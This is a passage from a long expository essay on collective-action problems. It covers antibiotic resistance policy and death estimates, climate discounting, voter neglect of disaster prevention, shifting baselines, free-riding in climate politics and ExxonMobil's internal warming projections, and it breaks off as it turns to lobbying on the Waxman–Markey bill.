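In the 1960s, British researchers traced resistant salmonella in people to calves. The government appointed a committee under the biologist Michael Swann, which reported in November 1969. It recommended that farmers should need a veterinary prescription to feed animals any antibiotic that doctors or vets relied on for treatment. Other antibiotics could stay on open sale as growth promoters.

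| Year | Measure |
|---:|---|
| 1971 | Britain stops the use of penicillin and tetracyclines as growth promoters |
| 1977 | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposes similar limits, which never take effect |
| 1986 | Sweden bans all antibiotic growth promoters |
| 1997 | The EU bans the growth promoter avoparcin |
| 1999 | The EU bans four more |
| 2006 | The EU bans the rest |
| 2017 | The US ends growth promotion with antibiotics that matter in human medicine |

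Britain restricted some drugs within two years, but vets could still prescribe them for whole herds, and farmers could switch to unrestricted ones. Reserving a drug for people doesn't protect it if farmers use a close chemical relative. Avoparcin seemed a safe choice because doctors didn't use it, but it is closely related to vancomycin, which became a last resort against resistant staphylococci. In the 1990s, researchers found vancomycin-resistant gut bacteria in animals that had eaten avoparcin.

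The American delay was longer. Congress told the FDA to wait for more research, and the agency formally withdrew its 1977 proposal in 2011. It then asked companies to stop selling medically important antibiotics for growth promotion, and from 2017 required a vet's approval for their use in feed and water. Sales of these drugs for farm animals fell by a third that year, to about 5.6 million kilograms. They were about 6 million in 2021, according to figures in Hunt and Kates, so most of the reduction lasted but sales didn't keep falling. Farmers may still give the drugs to healthy animals to prevent disease if a vet approves.

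### From O'Neill to the United Nations

In 2014, the British government asked the economist Jim O'Neill to review antimicrobial resistance. His final report in 2016 called for better sanitation, less antibiotic use on farms, rapid diagnostic tests and rewards for new drugs. He estimated that this would cost about $40 billion over ten years. He wanted rich countries to require by 2020 that doctors use a rapid test, where one existed, before prescribing antibiotics, but most family doctors still prescribe without one.

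The UN General Assembly held its first high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance in September 2016. Governments promised to write national action plans but set no numerical target for reducing resistance or drug use. Most countries now have a plan, but only about 11% were funding theirs in 2023, according to *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024).

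In a second UN declaration, in September 2024, governments set a target of reducing deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% between 2019 and 2030. They also aimed to have funded plans in at least 60% of countries by 2030. The first declaration, eight years earlier, had promised plans but set no target for deaths, and the new target isn't binding.

### How many people does resistance kill?

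Death certificates rarely mention resistance, so researchers have to estimate how many deaths it causes. Naghavi and colleagues first estimated how many people die with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and which infections and bacteria are responsible. They then estimated how often those bacteria are resistant and how much their resistance raises the risk of death.

Researchers count deaths from antibiotic resistance in two ways. Deaths associated with resistance would not have happened if the patient had had no infection. Deaths attributable to resistance would not have happened if the same infection had been susceptible to drugs. In 2021, there were roughly 24 attributable deaths for every 100 associated ones, so about three-quarters of the people who died with a resistant infection would probably have died even if the drugs had worked.

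| | 1990 | 2019 | 2021 | 2050 (forecast) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attributable deaths (millions) | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.91 |
| Associated deaths (millions) | 4.78 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 8.22 |
| Attributable deaths per 100,000 people | 19.8 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 20.4 |

The death rate fell between 1990 and 2019 even though resistance grew, because sepsis was prevented and treated more effectively. These improvements prevented 3.1 million associated deaths a year, which offset most of the increase from two sources. Greater resistance among the bacteria that cause these deaths added about 675,000 a year, and a larger, older population added another 2.5 million. Attributable deaths among children under five fell by 60% between 1990 and 2021, while those among people over 70 rose by about 90%.

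Ageing and population growth also account for most of the forecast rise. For people of the same age, the risk of dying from resistance is forecast to fall slightly by 2050. Without further measures, the researchers still expect the world to miss the target of a 10% cut in deaths by 2030.

All these figures depend heavily on modelling. The data linking sepsis to underlying causes of death came from only 23 countries, and the researchers assumed that resistance raises the risk of death equally in every country and age group. They estimated 1.00 to 1.28 million attributable deaths in 2021, but that range can't cover every error in the assumptions.

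The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) uses more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections, with data from 104 countries for 2023. One in six infections that year was resistant, and resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in over 40% of the combinations of bacteria and drugs that WHO tracked. But according to *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*, 48% of countries sent no data for 2023, and about half of those that did lacked reliable systems.

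Patchy testing can make resistance look more common than it is. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 infected patients have resistant bacteria. If the hospital tests everyone, it finds 10% resistance. If it tests only the 300 patients who aren't getting better, and they include all 100 resistant cases, it finds 33%. WHO adjusts its national estimates, but adjustments can't fully make up for missing tests.

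### The ten million figure

O'Neill's best-known claim was that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050, about five times the later forecast of attributable deaths.

de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, criticised almost every step behind the figure. The consultants who produced it took infection rates from a European network dominated by large specialist hospitals and applied them to whole countries, including countries outside Europe. To estimate infections outside the bloodstream, they used ratios from two small studies, one of which included only four bloodstream infections with the resistant staphylococcus in question.

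The consultants seem to have assumed that resistance would quickly rise by 40 percentage points and that infections would double. De Kraker and colleagues found no data to support either assumption. The consultants also assumed that each infection would stay as deadly as before, although better care was already reducing deaths from sepsis. The review gave no margin of error for its forecast of 10 million deaths.

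The two forecasts also cover different diseases. *Resistance proportions for eight priority antibiotic-bacterium combinations* explains that O'Neill's estimate of 700,000 deaths a year at the time of his review included drug-resistant malaria and HIV. Naghavi and colleagues counted only bacteria. This difference probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The 10 million figure was a poor forecast, but the critics agreed that the problem was serious and needed urgent action.

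### Too few new drugs

The supply of new antibiotics slowed after the 1980s. WHO counted 90 antibacterial treatments in clinical trials in 2025 and considered only 15 of them innovative.

Resistance is still badly managed partly because new antibiotics are scientifically hard to find. Between 1995 and 2001, GlaxoSmithKline ran 70 large searches for new antibacterial compounds and found only five promising leads. The hardest targets are Gram-negative bacteria, whose outer membrane keeps many drugs out.

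The other part is commercial, and *To Push or To Pull?* calls it a market failure. Companies usually earn more by selling more of a drug, but doctors should keep a new antibiotic in reserve. Patients also take an antibiotic for days, while they may take a heart drug for decades. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later.

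Health services can fix this with a subscription, which pays a company for access to a drug instead of for each dose. In 2022, England's health service began paying up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much its doctors used them. The companies earn nothing extra from overuse, and doctors can save the drugs for patients who need them.

But one country's subscription can't support a new drug. The American legal scholar Kevin Outterson estimated in 2021 that a company would need about $3.1 billion in such payments worldwide over ten years. England's fee would cover about 4% of that, which is close to the UK's share of the world economy. Other countries would have to pay their shares too, but each could benefit from the drug without paying. New antibiotics therefore have their own free-rider problem, which limits on use can't solve. A US bill to create similar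 subscriptions, first introduced in 2020, had not passed five years later.

### Does the commons label fit?

Jamrozik and Heriot doubt that a commons dilemma explains most misuse, because the user often gains nothing. Nearly a third of antibiotic prescriptions outside hospitals do not benefit the patient, and many others are for longer courses or broader drugs than the patient needs. In these cases, both the patient and the community would be better off if doctors prescribed less.

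Doctors often prescribe in such cases because they can't tell whether an infection is bacterial, or because they fear colleagues will blame them if an untreated patient gets worse. Some also profit from the drugs they sell. Better information can reduce such misuse without anyone making a sacrifice. In a 2016 trial, Michael Hallsworth and colleagues found that family doctors in England prescribed 3.3% fewer antibiotics after learning from a letter that they were prescribing more than most of their peers. The effect was small, but the letter was cheap and imposed no penalty.

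Jamrozik and Heriot, like Giubilini, point out that users bear part of the harm themselves. This objection is stronger for bacteria that spread slowly than for those that spread easily. According to Hunt and Kates, nearly 4% of new tuberculosis infections in 2012 were resistant to the two main drugs, and in Eastern Europe and Central Asia the share was as high as 20%. Many of these patients had resistant infections because of other people's earlier treatment.

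The label also leaves out the lack of access that Weldon and colleagues describe. GARDP, a non-profit that develops antibiotics, estimated in 2025 that only about 7% of patients with certain highly resistant infections in eight low- and middle-income countries received an appropriate drug.

The anthropologist Clare Chandler describes antibiotics as part of society's infrastructure, because they make up for dirty water, crowded farms and overworked clinics. The historian Claas Kirchhelle has shown how countries and professions have treated farm and medical use as separate problems with separate solutions. On these views, telling individuals to use fewer antibiotics will achieve little as long as their conditions make them rely on the drugs.

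The forecasts by Naghavi and colleagues give this wider view some support. Better care and access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria could prevent 11 million. But the first figure includes deaths from infections that aren't resistant, so the comparison overstates the advantage of better care as a response to resistance.

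The history of deaths from infection gives good reason to doubt that resistance would return us to the conditions of 1900, but little reason to think it is a minor problem. Some economic historians think the danger is overstated because these deaths fell steeply before antibiotics existed. In the United States, they dropped from 797 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 283 in 1937, mostly thanks to better living conditions and public health, and losing antibiotics would not undo those gains. But the rate then fell about three times as fast, reaching 75 by 1952. Seema Jayachandran, Adriana Lleras-Muney and Kimberly Smith estimated that sulfa drugs, which came into use shortly before penicillin, cut US deaths from pneumonia by 17 to 32%. Surgeons and cancer doctors also now rely on antibiotics for treatments that hardly existed in 1937.

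Antibiotic resistance is most clearly a commons problem when resistance spreads easily and the drug benefits its user. Giving antibiotics to livestock to promote growth is a good example, because farmers gained from a use that put other people at risk.

### Countries that cut farm use

Danish farmers stopped using antibiotics as growth promoters between 1998 and 2000, partly by voluntary agreement. Total antibiotic use in Danish livestock fell from about 206 tonnes in 1994 to 94 tonnes in 2001. Pig production kept growing, although vets had to treat more piglets for diarrhoea.

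Resistance also fell after Denmark banned the growth promoter avoparcin in 1995. In chickens, the share of one species of gut bacteria that was resistant to vancomycin dropped from 73% to 6% in five years. In pigs, resistance hardly changed until farmers also stopped using another growth promoter, tylosin, because the bacteria carried the genes for resistance to both drugs together. Antibiotics can therefore become effective again, but sometimes only if farmers stop using more than one drug.

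The Netherlands was one of Europe's heaviest users of farm antibiotics in 2007, though its doctors prescribed very few. The government aimed to halve sales of farm antibiotics between 2009 and 2013, and they fell by more than half. By 2022, sales were more than 70% below the 2009 level. An independent authority compares each farm's use with that of similar farms, so heavy users are easy to identify. Ostrom found similar monitoring in lasting commons, but the Dutch system is national and backed by the state.

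In the United Kingdom, antibiotic sales for food-producing animals fell by more than half between 2014 and 2022, relative to the weight of livestock. Farming groups set most of the reduction targets themselves, under pressure from the government and supermarkets.

It is less clear how much these cuts have helped people. In a 2017 review, Karen Tang and colleagues found that restricting farm antibiotics typically reduced the share of resistant bacteria in animals by about 15 percentage points. They found far fewer studies of people, mostly farm workers and others in direct contact with animals.

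All three countries are rich, with good veterinary services and records, and their farms use only a small share of the world's antibiotics. A draft of the 2024 UN declaration would have committed governments to cutting antimicrobial use in farming worldwide by 30% by 2030. In the final version, governments committed only to reducing it "meaningfully".

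## How do delay and slow change weaken the response?

A farmer who stops giving pigs antibiotics to make them grow faster earns less this year, while the patients who benefit may fall ill decades from now. Cutting emissions and leaving cod in the sea also require sacrifices now for a later benefit. The delay can make the benefit look small in a cost-benefit analysis, and politicians may get little credit for it. If the harm also builds slowly, people may not notice it getting worse.

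### What is damage in a century worth today?

Economists usually discount a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting, called the discount rate. At 4.5%, for example, $1,045 next year counts the same as $1,000 now. A common formula for the rate comes from the work of the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + η × g

Here r is the discount rate and g is how fast consumption per person grows. η (eta) is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. δ (delta) is pure time preference, or how much less a person's wellbeing counts for each year it lies in the future.

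In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives a rate of 1.4%. He put δ above zero only because a catastrophe might wipe out humanity. The economist William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2. With g at 1.5%, those values give a rate of 4.5%.

The table shows what $1 million of future damage is worth today at these rates and at 2%.

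| Years until the damage | At 1.4% | At 2% | At 4.5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | $757,000 | $673,000 | $415,000 |
| 50 | $499,000 | $372,000 | $111,000 |
| 100 | $249,000 | $138,000 | $12,000 |
| 200 | $62,000 | $19,000 | $150 |

A measure that costs $50,000 today and prevents $1 million of damage in a century is worth its cost at a discount rate of 1.4%, but not at 4.5%. Stern concluded that governments should cut emissions sharply at once, while Nordhaus preferred a carbon tax that started low and rose over time. When Nordhaus put Stern's approach to discounting into his own model, the resulting tax for 2015 was about ten times higher. They therefore disagreed much more about discounting than about climate science.

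They were also partly answering different questions. Stern asked how much people today ought to care about later generations, and he saw no reason to care less about people because they were born later. Nordhaus asked what return people demand on their investments. If investments earn 4.5% a year, $12,000 set aside today grows to about $1 million in a century, so spending $50,000 now to prevent $1 million of damage then looks foolish.

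But this works only if somebody actually invests the $12,000, leaves it alone for a century and gives the proceeds to the people who suffer the damage. Market returns show how people treat their own money, so they can't settle how much weight to give people born in 2100, who have no say in today's markets. The economist Partha Dasgupta, however, objected that Stern's values would require people today to save an implausibly large share of their income for descendants who will probably be richer.

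Experts have since moved closer to Stern's rate. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed specialists and found that more than three-quarters would accept a rate of 2% for risk-free benefits. Most respondents' recommended rates did not follow the simple Ramsey formula, so they agreed more on the number than on the reasons for it. Nesje, Freeman and colleagues extended the survey to philosophers, who largely agreed with the economists about climate policy, but for different reasons.

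Discounting explains less of the inaction than the size of this dispute suggests. Even Nordhaus's higher rate justified a worldwide carbon tax, at a time when most of the world's emissions carried no price. The cod stock collapsed within about three years of the scientists' 1989 advice, and discounting at 4.5% a year only reduces $1 million of damage three years away to $876,000.

People may also be much more impatient than any of these rates imply. In Jacquet and colleagues' climate game, a seven-week wait for the bonus seems to have weakened cooperation, although an annual discount rate of 4.5% would reduce the bonus's value by only 0.6% over that time.

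### Voters who reward the rescue

Politicians also have a reason to neglect prevention because they may leave office before its benefits appear. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward prevention. They compared county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county over the previous three years.

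When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no measurable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle. They put the total benefit at about $15, assuming that money could otherwise earn 4% a year and that the defences lose 6% of their effect each year. Under those assumptions, the saving in each cycle is worth about a third less than in the one before.

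The estimate is rough, with a statistical margin of error that runs from about $1.60 to $13 saved in the first cycle. It is also an average, and further projects would probably save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. But even the low end exceeds the cost, and the calculation already includes a fairly high discount rate, so ordinary discounting can't justify spending so little on prevention.

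The paper's results don't point to simple impatience, although its title attributes them to myopia. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and voters gave no credit even for preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term. Who got the money mattered more. Relief won votes when the government paid it to individuals, but not when the money went to shared benefits such as clearing debris.

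Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals rather than to shared benefits, which is too little to show whether voters would reward prevention they received personally. Some of voters' apparent short-sightedness may therefore be indifference to public goods.

Later research also suggests that voters are more patient than the title implies. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) found that the German government's relief after the 2002 Elbe flood raised the ruling party's vote in the affected areas by about seven percentage points that year, and that about a quarter of the gain remained at the next election, in 2005. Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews (2012) asked Americans about public pension reforms and found less support when the benefits came later, largely because people doubted the benefits would ever arrive. A government could reduce that doubt, for example by putting the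 money in a fund that later governments can't easily spend.

A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. Experts called California's weak levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, although most of the money was for levees hundreds of kilometres away.

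Interest faded faster in New Orleans itself. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The drop is probably smaller than it looks, because the first survey counted people's top two choices and the second counted only one.

### Losing track of what was normal

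A harm that builds slowly may never produce a disaster like Katrina. Suppose a fish stock shrinks by 2% a year for 60 years, and three people fish it in turn for 20 years each. The stock shrinks by 70% over the 60 years, but by only a third during each person's turn. If each person takes the stock they started with as normal, none of them will notice the full loss.

The biologist Daniel Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome in a 1995 essay. He thought fisheries scientists tended to measure decline from the start of their own careers. Northern cod shows how much the starting point matters. The spawning stock has recovered strongly since the 1990s but is still only about a third of its size in the early 1960s.

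Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, looked for the same effect among 108 Mexican fishers of three generations. When asked which species had once been common and were now depleted, the oldest fishers named five times as many as the youngest. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, as young fishers had on theirs.

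The comparison of best days is weaker than it looks, because someone who has fished for forty years has had more chances of an exceptional day than someone who has fished for five, and may remember it as better than it was. Other evidence doesn't depend on record catches. In the Brazilian town of Arraial do Cabo, 73% of older fishermen who hauled nets from the beach said people had overfished a certain shark, while beginners thought it was naturally rare, according to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* also found that older fishers tended to report a larger decline since 1970 than younger ones.

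These studies are good evidence that baselines shift, but they don't show how much the shift weakens the response. Newfoundland's inshore fishers did notice that cod were declining, but their complaints made little difference to the quotas.

Baselines can also shift within a few years. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion US Twitter posts from 2014 to 2016. They counted how often people in each county mentioned the weather, and compared each week's temperature with the 1980s average for that week.

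People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual, but only while the change was new. After about five years of unusually cold weather at the same time of year, the cold no longer prompted extra posts. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier. Yet the weather still affected their mood. Posts that didn't mention it were more negative in extreme temperatures, even after five to ten years of them.

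People who compare the present with conditions about five years ago miss most of a slow change. The planet is warming by little more than 0.1°C every five years, so they miss more than nine-tenths of the 1.4°C of warming since pre-industrial times. Moore and colleagues applied their estimates to climate projections for the United States with very high emissions and found that about a quarter of the years in this century would still seem cooler than normal to people living through them.

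The study measured what people talk about, not what they believe or how they vote, so someone may stop posting about the heat and still want lower emissions. The results for hot weather were less precise than those for cold weather, and they were clear only in humid places.

### Did the lake freeze?

Gradual change may be easier to notice when people are shown something that either happens or doesn't. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in experiments reported in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (2025). They told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over 80 years, and the other half saw a graph of whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both graphs.

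People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They also thought the town's temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. The result was similar with real records from five lakes, with ratings of 7.8 and 6.7. But the researchers chose the lakes with the strongest trends, so records from most lakes would probably have a smaller effect.

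A second experiment helps explain the difference. When asked, 73% of people who saw a lake graph said the data contained a marked break from the usual pattern, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The chance of freezing had actually declined steadily in every graph. A statistical model designed to find sudden shifts also detected breaks that weren't there. The ordinary ups and downs in a temperature graph can hide a small change in the average, while a run of unfrozen winters stands out in a lake graph.

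Emotion may also play a part, since people may care more about skating than about temperature. The researchers tested this by relabelling the same yes-or-no data as winters above or below 29°F. The new labels reduced the effect when the trend was weak, but made little difference when the trend was clear.

The lake graph therefore works partly by giving a false impression that the change was sudden, which should worry anyone who wants to use it to inform people. But a lake that no longer freezes is useless to skaters, however gradually the winters warmed, so the graph also shows a real consequence that the temperature curve leaves out. The experiments took about two minutes and measured only people's ratings. They don't show that seeing the graph would lead anyone to pay more for fuel or vote differently.

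### A level that rises while emissions fall

Even people who notice a slow change may misjudge how soon they need to act. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air like water in a bath. The level rises as long as more flows in than drains out, even if someone is turning down the tap.

Suppose people emit 40 units a year, and forests and oceans remove 20. Emissions then fall by 2 units a year until they reach 20. That takes ten years, during which the amount in the air rises by another 90 units, so the level is at its highest yet when emissions have halved. In reality the amount removed would vary from year to year, but the level would still rise whenever emissions exceeded removals.

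John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney (2007) gave a problem like this to 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most of them trained in science, engineering or economics. The students saw a graph in which carbon dioxide in the air rose gradually and then levelled off, and had to sketch the emissions that would produce it. Eighty-four percent of them drew something physically impossible. Many drew emissions that also rose and levelled off, far above what nature removes. They seem to have assumed that emissions and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air move together.

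This mistake makes waiting seem safe, because if the level fell as soon as emissions did, governments could wait until the damage was obvious and then fix it quickly. In later experiments, Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) found that well-educated people made similar mistakes in much simpler problems, even one about customers entering and leaving a shop. But Helen Fischer and colleagues (2015) found that people did better when they got the problem in words instead of graphs, so part of the difficulty may be in reading the graphs.

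The physical lag is also easy to exaggerate. Climate scientists expect warming to stop within years of net carbon dioxide emissions reaching zero, although the seas would keep rising for much longer. But the effect of smaller cuts is hard to see because temperatures vary naturally from year to year. Bjørn Samset and colleagues (2020) estimated that even large cuts could take decades to show up clearly in the global temperature record, so a government that made them would have little to show voters at the next election.

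### Pensions, dykes and forests

Societies pay for many things whose benefits come decades later, so delay can't be the whole explanation. In 1997, Canada's federal and provincial governments agreed to raise pension contributions from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003, after actuaries warned that the pension fund would run out by 2015. Sweden has required landowners to replant forests after felling since 1903, although the new trees may take 60 to 100 years to mature. The Dutch spent more than four decades building the Delta Works, a system of dams and storm barriers, after a flood killed over 1,800 people in 1953.

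In each case, much of the benefit goes to the people who pay. Canadian workers earn a right to their own pensions. A Swedish landowner who plants trees can sell the half-grown forest for more than bare ground, without waiting for the harvest. Dutch taxpayers live behind the barriers they pay for, and the state can make all of them contribute. By contrast, most of the benefit of one country's emissions cuts goes to people abroad, many of them not yet born, and no authority can make other countries contribute.

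Groups also fail when there is hardly any delay. In Milinski and colleagues' climate game, for example, half of the groups facing the highest risk failed.

But delay can weaken the response even when the people who pay would benefit. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began strengthening the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. Healy and Malhotra report that it later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and that the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005.

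## Was the obstacle free-riding or organised opposition?

Economists usually attribute weak climate policy to free-riding between countries, since most of the benefit of each country's emissions cuts goes to other countries. Some political scientists think the main conflict is within countries, between people who would lose money or jobs from climate policy and people who would gain.

If free-riding is the obstacle, governments should become more willing to act once a treaty makes others act too. But even a perfect treaty would give organised opponents such as coal companies no reason to stop fighting. They would lose even more if every country acted than if only their own did, because they could no longer export their coal.

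### Why a few companies organise and millions of people don't

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a much larger one. Suppose a climate law would cost five companies $100 million each and benefit 100 million people by $10 each. A $10 million campaign by either side would shift the law's chance of passing by 20 percentage points.

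| | Five companies | 100 million people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total at stake | $500 million | $1 billion |
| At stake for each member | $100 million | $10 |
| Average value of the campaign to the group | $100 million | $200 million |
| Average value of the campaign to each member | $20 million | $2 |

Any one of the companies would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign itself. The people who would benefit from the law could fund their own campaign with 10 cents each, but no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so everyone has a reason to leave the funding to others. Losing the law is a diffuse cost for them, meaning it is spread so thinly over many people that few have reason to organise against it. Better information hardly helps, because someone who learns that the law is worth $20 to them rather than $10 still has no reason to send the 10 cents.

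Olson's account therefore also involves free-riding, but among citizens rather than countries. Opponents of a law can win partly because its supporters free-ride on one another.

Olson thought that the large groups that do organise usually manage it by making membership compulsory, as some trade unions could, or by offering members something that outsiders couldn't get, such as insurance. Mass protests are harder to explain this way. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in 1970, though none of them could expect their own attendance to clean the air. In 2018, French drivers organised on social media, blocked roads across the country and made the government drop a rise in fuel tax that would have cost each of them fairly little. Olson's theory is better at predicting who will lobby on the details of a law year after year than who will join a protest.

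### Do governments wait for one another?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger reasoned that if free-riding were the main obstacle to climate policy, governments would match one another's policies and do little unless a treaty stopped others from free-riding. They found little evidence of either pattern. Governments adopted climate policies whatever other countries did, with or without such a treaty.

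Several events fit this view. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and Norway and Sweden followed in 1991, before the UN climate convention existed. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, but the European Union and Japan ratified it the next year. When the United States first left the Paris Agreement, in 2020, no other country left.

Aklin and Mildenberger also argue that evidence for free-riding often fits domestic conflict equally well. In 1997, for example, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. The senators may have feared that others would free-ride. But coal, oil and car companies were campaigning against a treaty, and other countries' inaction gave them a good argument whether or not it was their real concern.

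Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that neither of the predictions Aklin and Mildenberger tested follows from standard models of free-riding. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, and one country suffers $10 of it. That country gains from any cut that costs it less than $10 a tonne, so it will make those cuts without a treaty. The world would gain from cuts costing up to $100 a tonne. Free-riding therefore leads countries to cut emissions too little, rather than not at all.

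The country in the example also has no reason to copy others, because each tonne it cuts saves it $10 whatever they do. Each fisher in the bay likewise gained 8 by adding a boat, whatever the others did. If damage per tonne falls as the world cuts emissions, cuts by other countries give this one a reason to do less.

Kennard and Schnakenberg are right that an early carbon tax is logically consistent with free-riding. But their defence makes free-riding harder to test, because the model now allows governments both to act and to be indifferent to what others do. Aklin and Mildenberger replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). Their original findings still count against a popular argument for treaties, that governments hold back mainly because they are waiting for others.

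How much a country does is a better test of free-riding than whether it does anything. Sweden accounts for about half a percent of the world economy. If it bears a similar share of the damage, it should be willing to pay only about 50 cents to avoid a tonne in the example above, yet its carbon tax is more than $100 a tonne. National self-interest can't easily explain that. Many other governments heavily subsidise petrol and gas, which free-riding doesn't explain either, since a free-rider has no reason to pay people to emit more. Domestic politics explains these subsidies better, though they often benefit households and drivers as well as companies.

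Sweden's tax also shows why other countries' policies matter. For many years, manufacturers paid a much lower rate than households because the government feared they would lose business to foreign competitors that paid no such tax. Steel and chemical companies can oppose a climate law at home because other countries don't have one. A treaty that covered their competitors would weaken that objection, but it wouldn't win over the owners of coal mines.

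### Evidence that countries respond to each other

*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* finds that other countries have together pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes of emissions cuts under the Paris Agreement for each tonne the United States has pledged, depending on the target year and the method. The paper suggests that American policy may prompt cuts elsewhere. But other countries emit roughly nine times as much as the United States, so the ratio would be about nine if every country independently pledged the same percentage cut. The comparison shows that other countries didn't leave all the cuts to the United States, but it doesn't show that they were responding to American policy.

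Changes in the pledges provide somewhat better evidence. Between 2015 and 2021, governments tended to strengthen their targets more if the countries they worked with in international organisations had already set strong ones. Strong targets among trading partners didn't appear to make them do less. Governments seem to have encouraged one another, although countries in the same organisations also tend to have similar politics, and stronger targets don't guarantee lower emissions.

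In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) used three experiments in ten major emitting countries to test how the public reacts to other countries' climate pledges. Unconditional pledges raised support for climate action, but promises to cut emissions only if others did too did not. Voters therefore seem to care what other countries do, which a purely domestic explanation leaves out. But bargaining over who goes first may not win their support.

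### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Companies that oppose a law can also try to persuade the public that there is no problem. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared the oil company's public statements with its own research. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 warming projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003.

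Ten of ExxonMobil's 16 warming projections matched later temperatures within the margin of error. Twelve did after Supran and colleagues allowed for differences between expected and actual greenhouse gas levels. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, while academic and government scientists expected 0.19°C. The company's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that researchers had detected it.

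The company's executives gave the public a different impression. An internal memo from 1988 proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999, chief executive Lee Raymond described climate models as "completely unproven". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's own scientists had projected in 1982 that the difference in warming would be 1.3°C.

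The study shows that Exxon executives contradicted research that their own company had paid for and, in some cases, published. It is weaker evidence that Exxon hid something nobody else knew. Five of the twelve documents containing projections were published scientific papers, and four of the projections came from outside researchers. A government that wanted a reliable forecast in 1985 could have got one without Exxon's help.

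ExxonMobil says its critics have misrepresented internal scientific debate as a campaign of deception. In a 2020 comment on an earlier study by Supran and Oreskes, company vice-president Vijay Swarup objected that the study combined statements from Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. That is a fair objection to using Mobil's old advertisements as evidence of what Exxon told the public, but it doesn't apply to Tillerson, who ran the merged company. ExxonMobil also cites a New York judge's 2019 ruling in its favour, but that case was about whether it had misled investors over the cost of future climate rules, not the public about the science.

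Supran told the Potsdam Institute that the projections were the "nail-in-the-coffin" for the company's defence. He and Oreskes aren't neutral, since both have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in those companies. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which backs climate campaigns, also helped fund the study by Supran and colleagues. Their account of the company's motives calls for more caution than their figures, because anyone can compare the projections with the temperature record.

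None of this shows how much the public doubt delayed climate policy. Canada's government accepted the science, and the country still exceeded its Kyoto limit. Doubt can help opponents defeat a law, but they can also win by arguing that the law would cost too much.

### What $700 million of lobbying bought

The effect of lobbying is easier to estimate for a single bill. In June 2009, the US House of Representatives narrowly passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have limited most of the country's greenhouse gas emissions by requiring companies to hold a tradable permit for each tonne they emitted. The Senate never voted on the bill.

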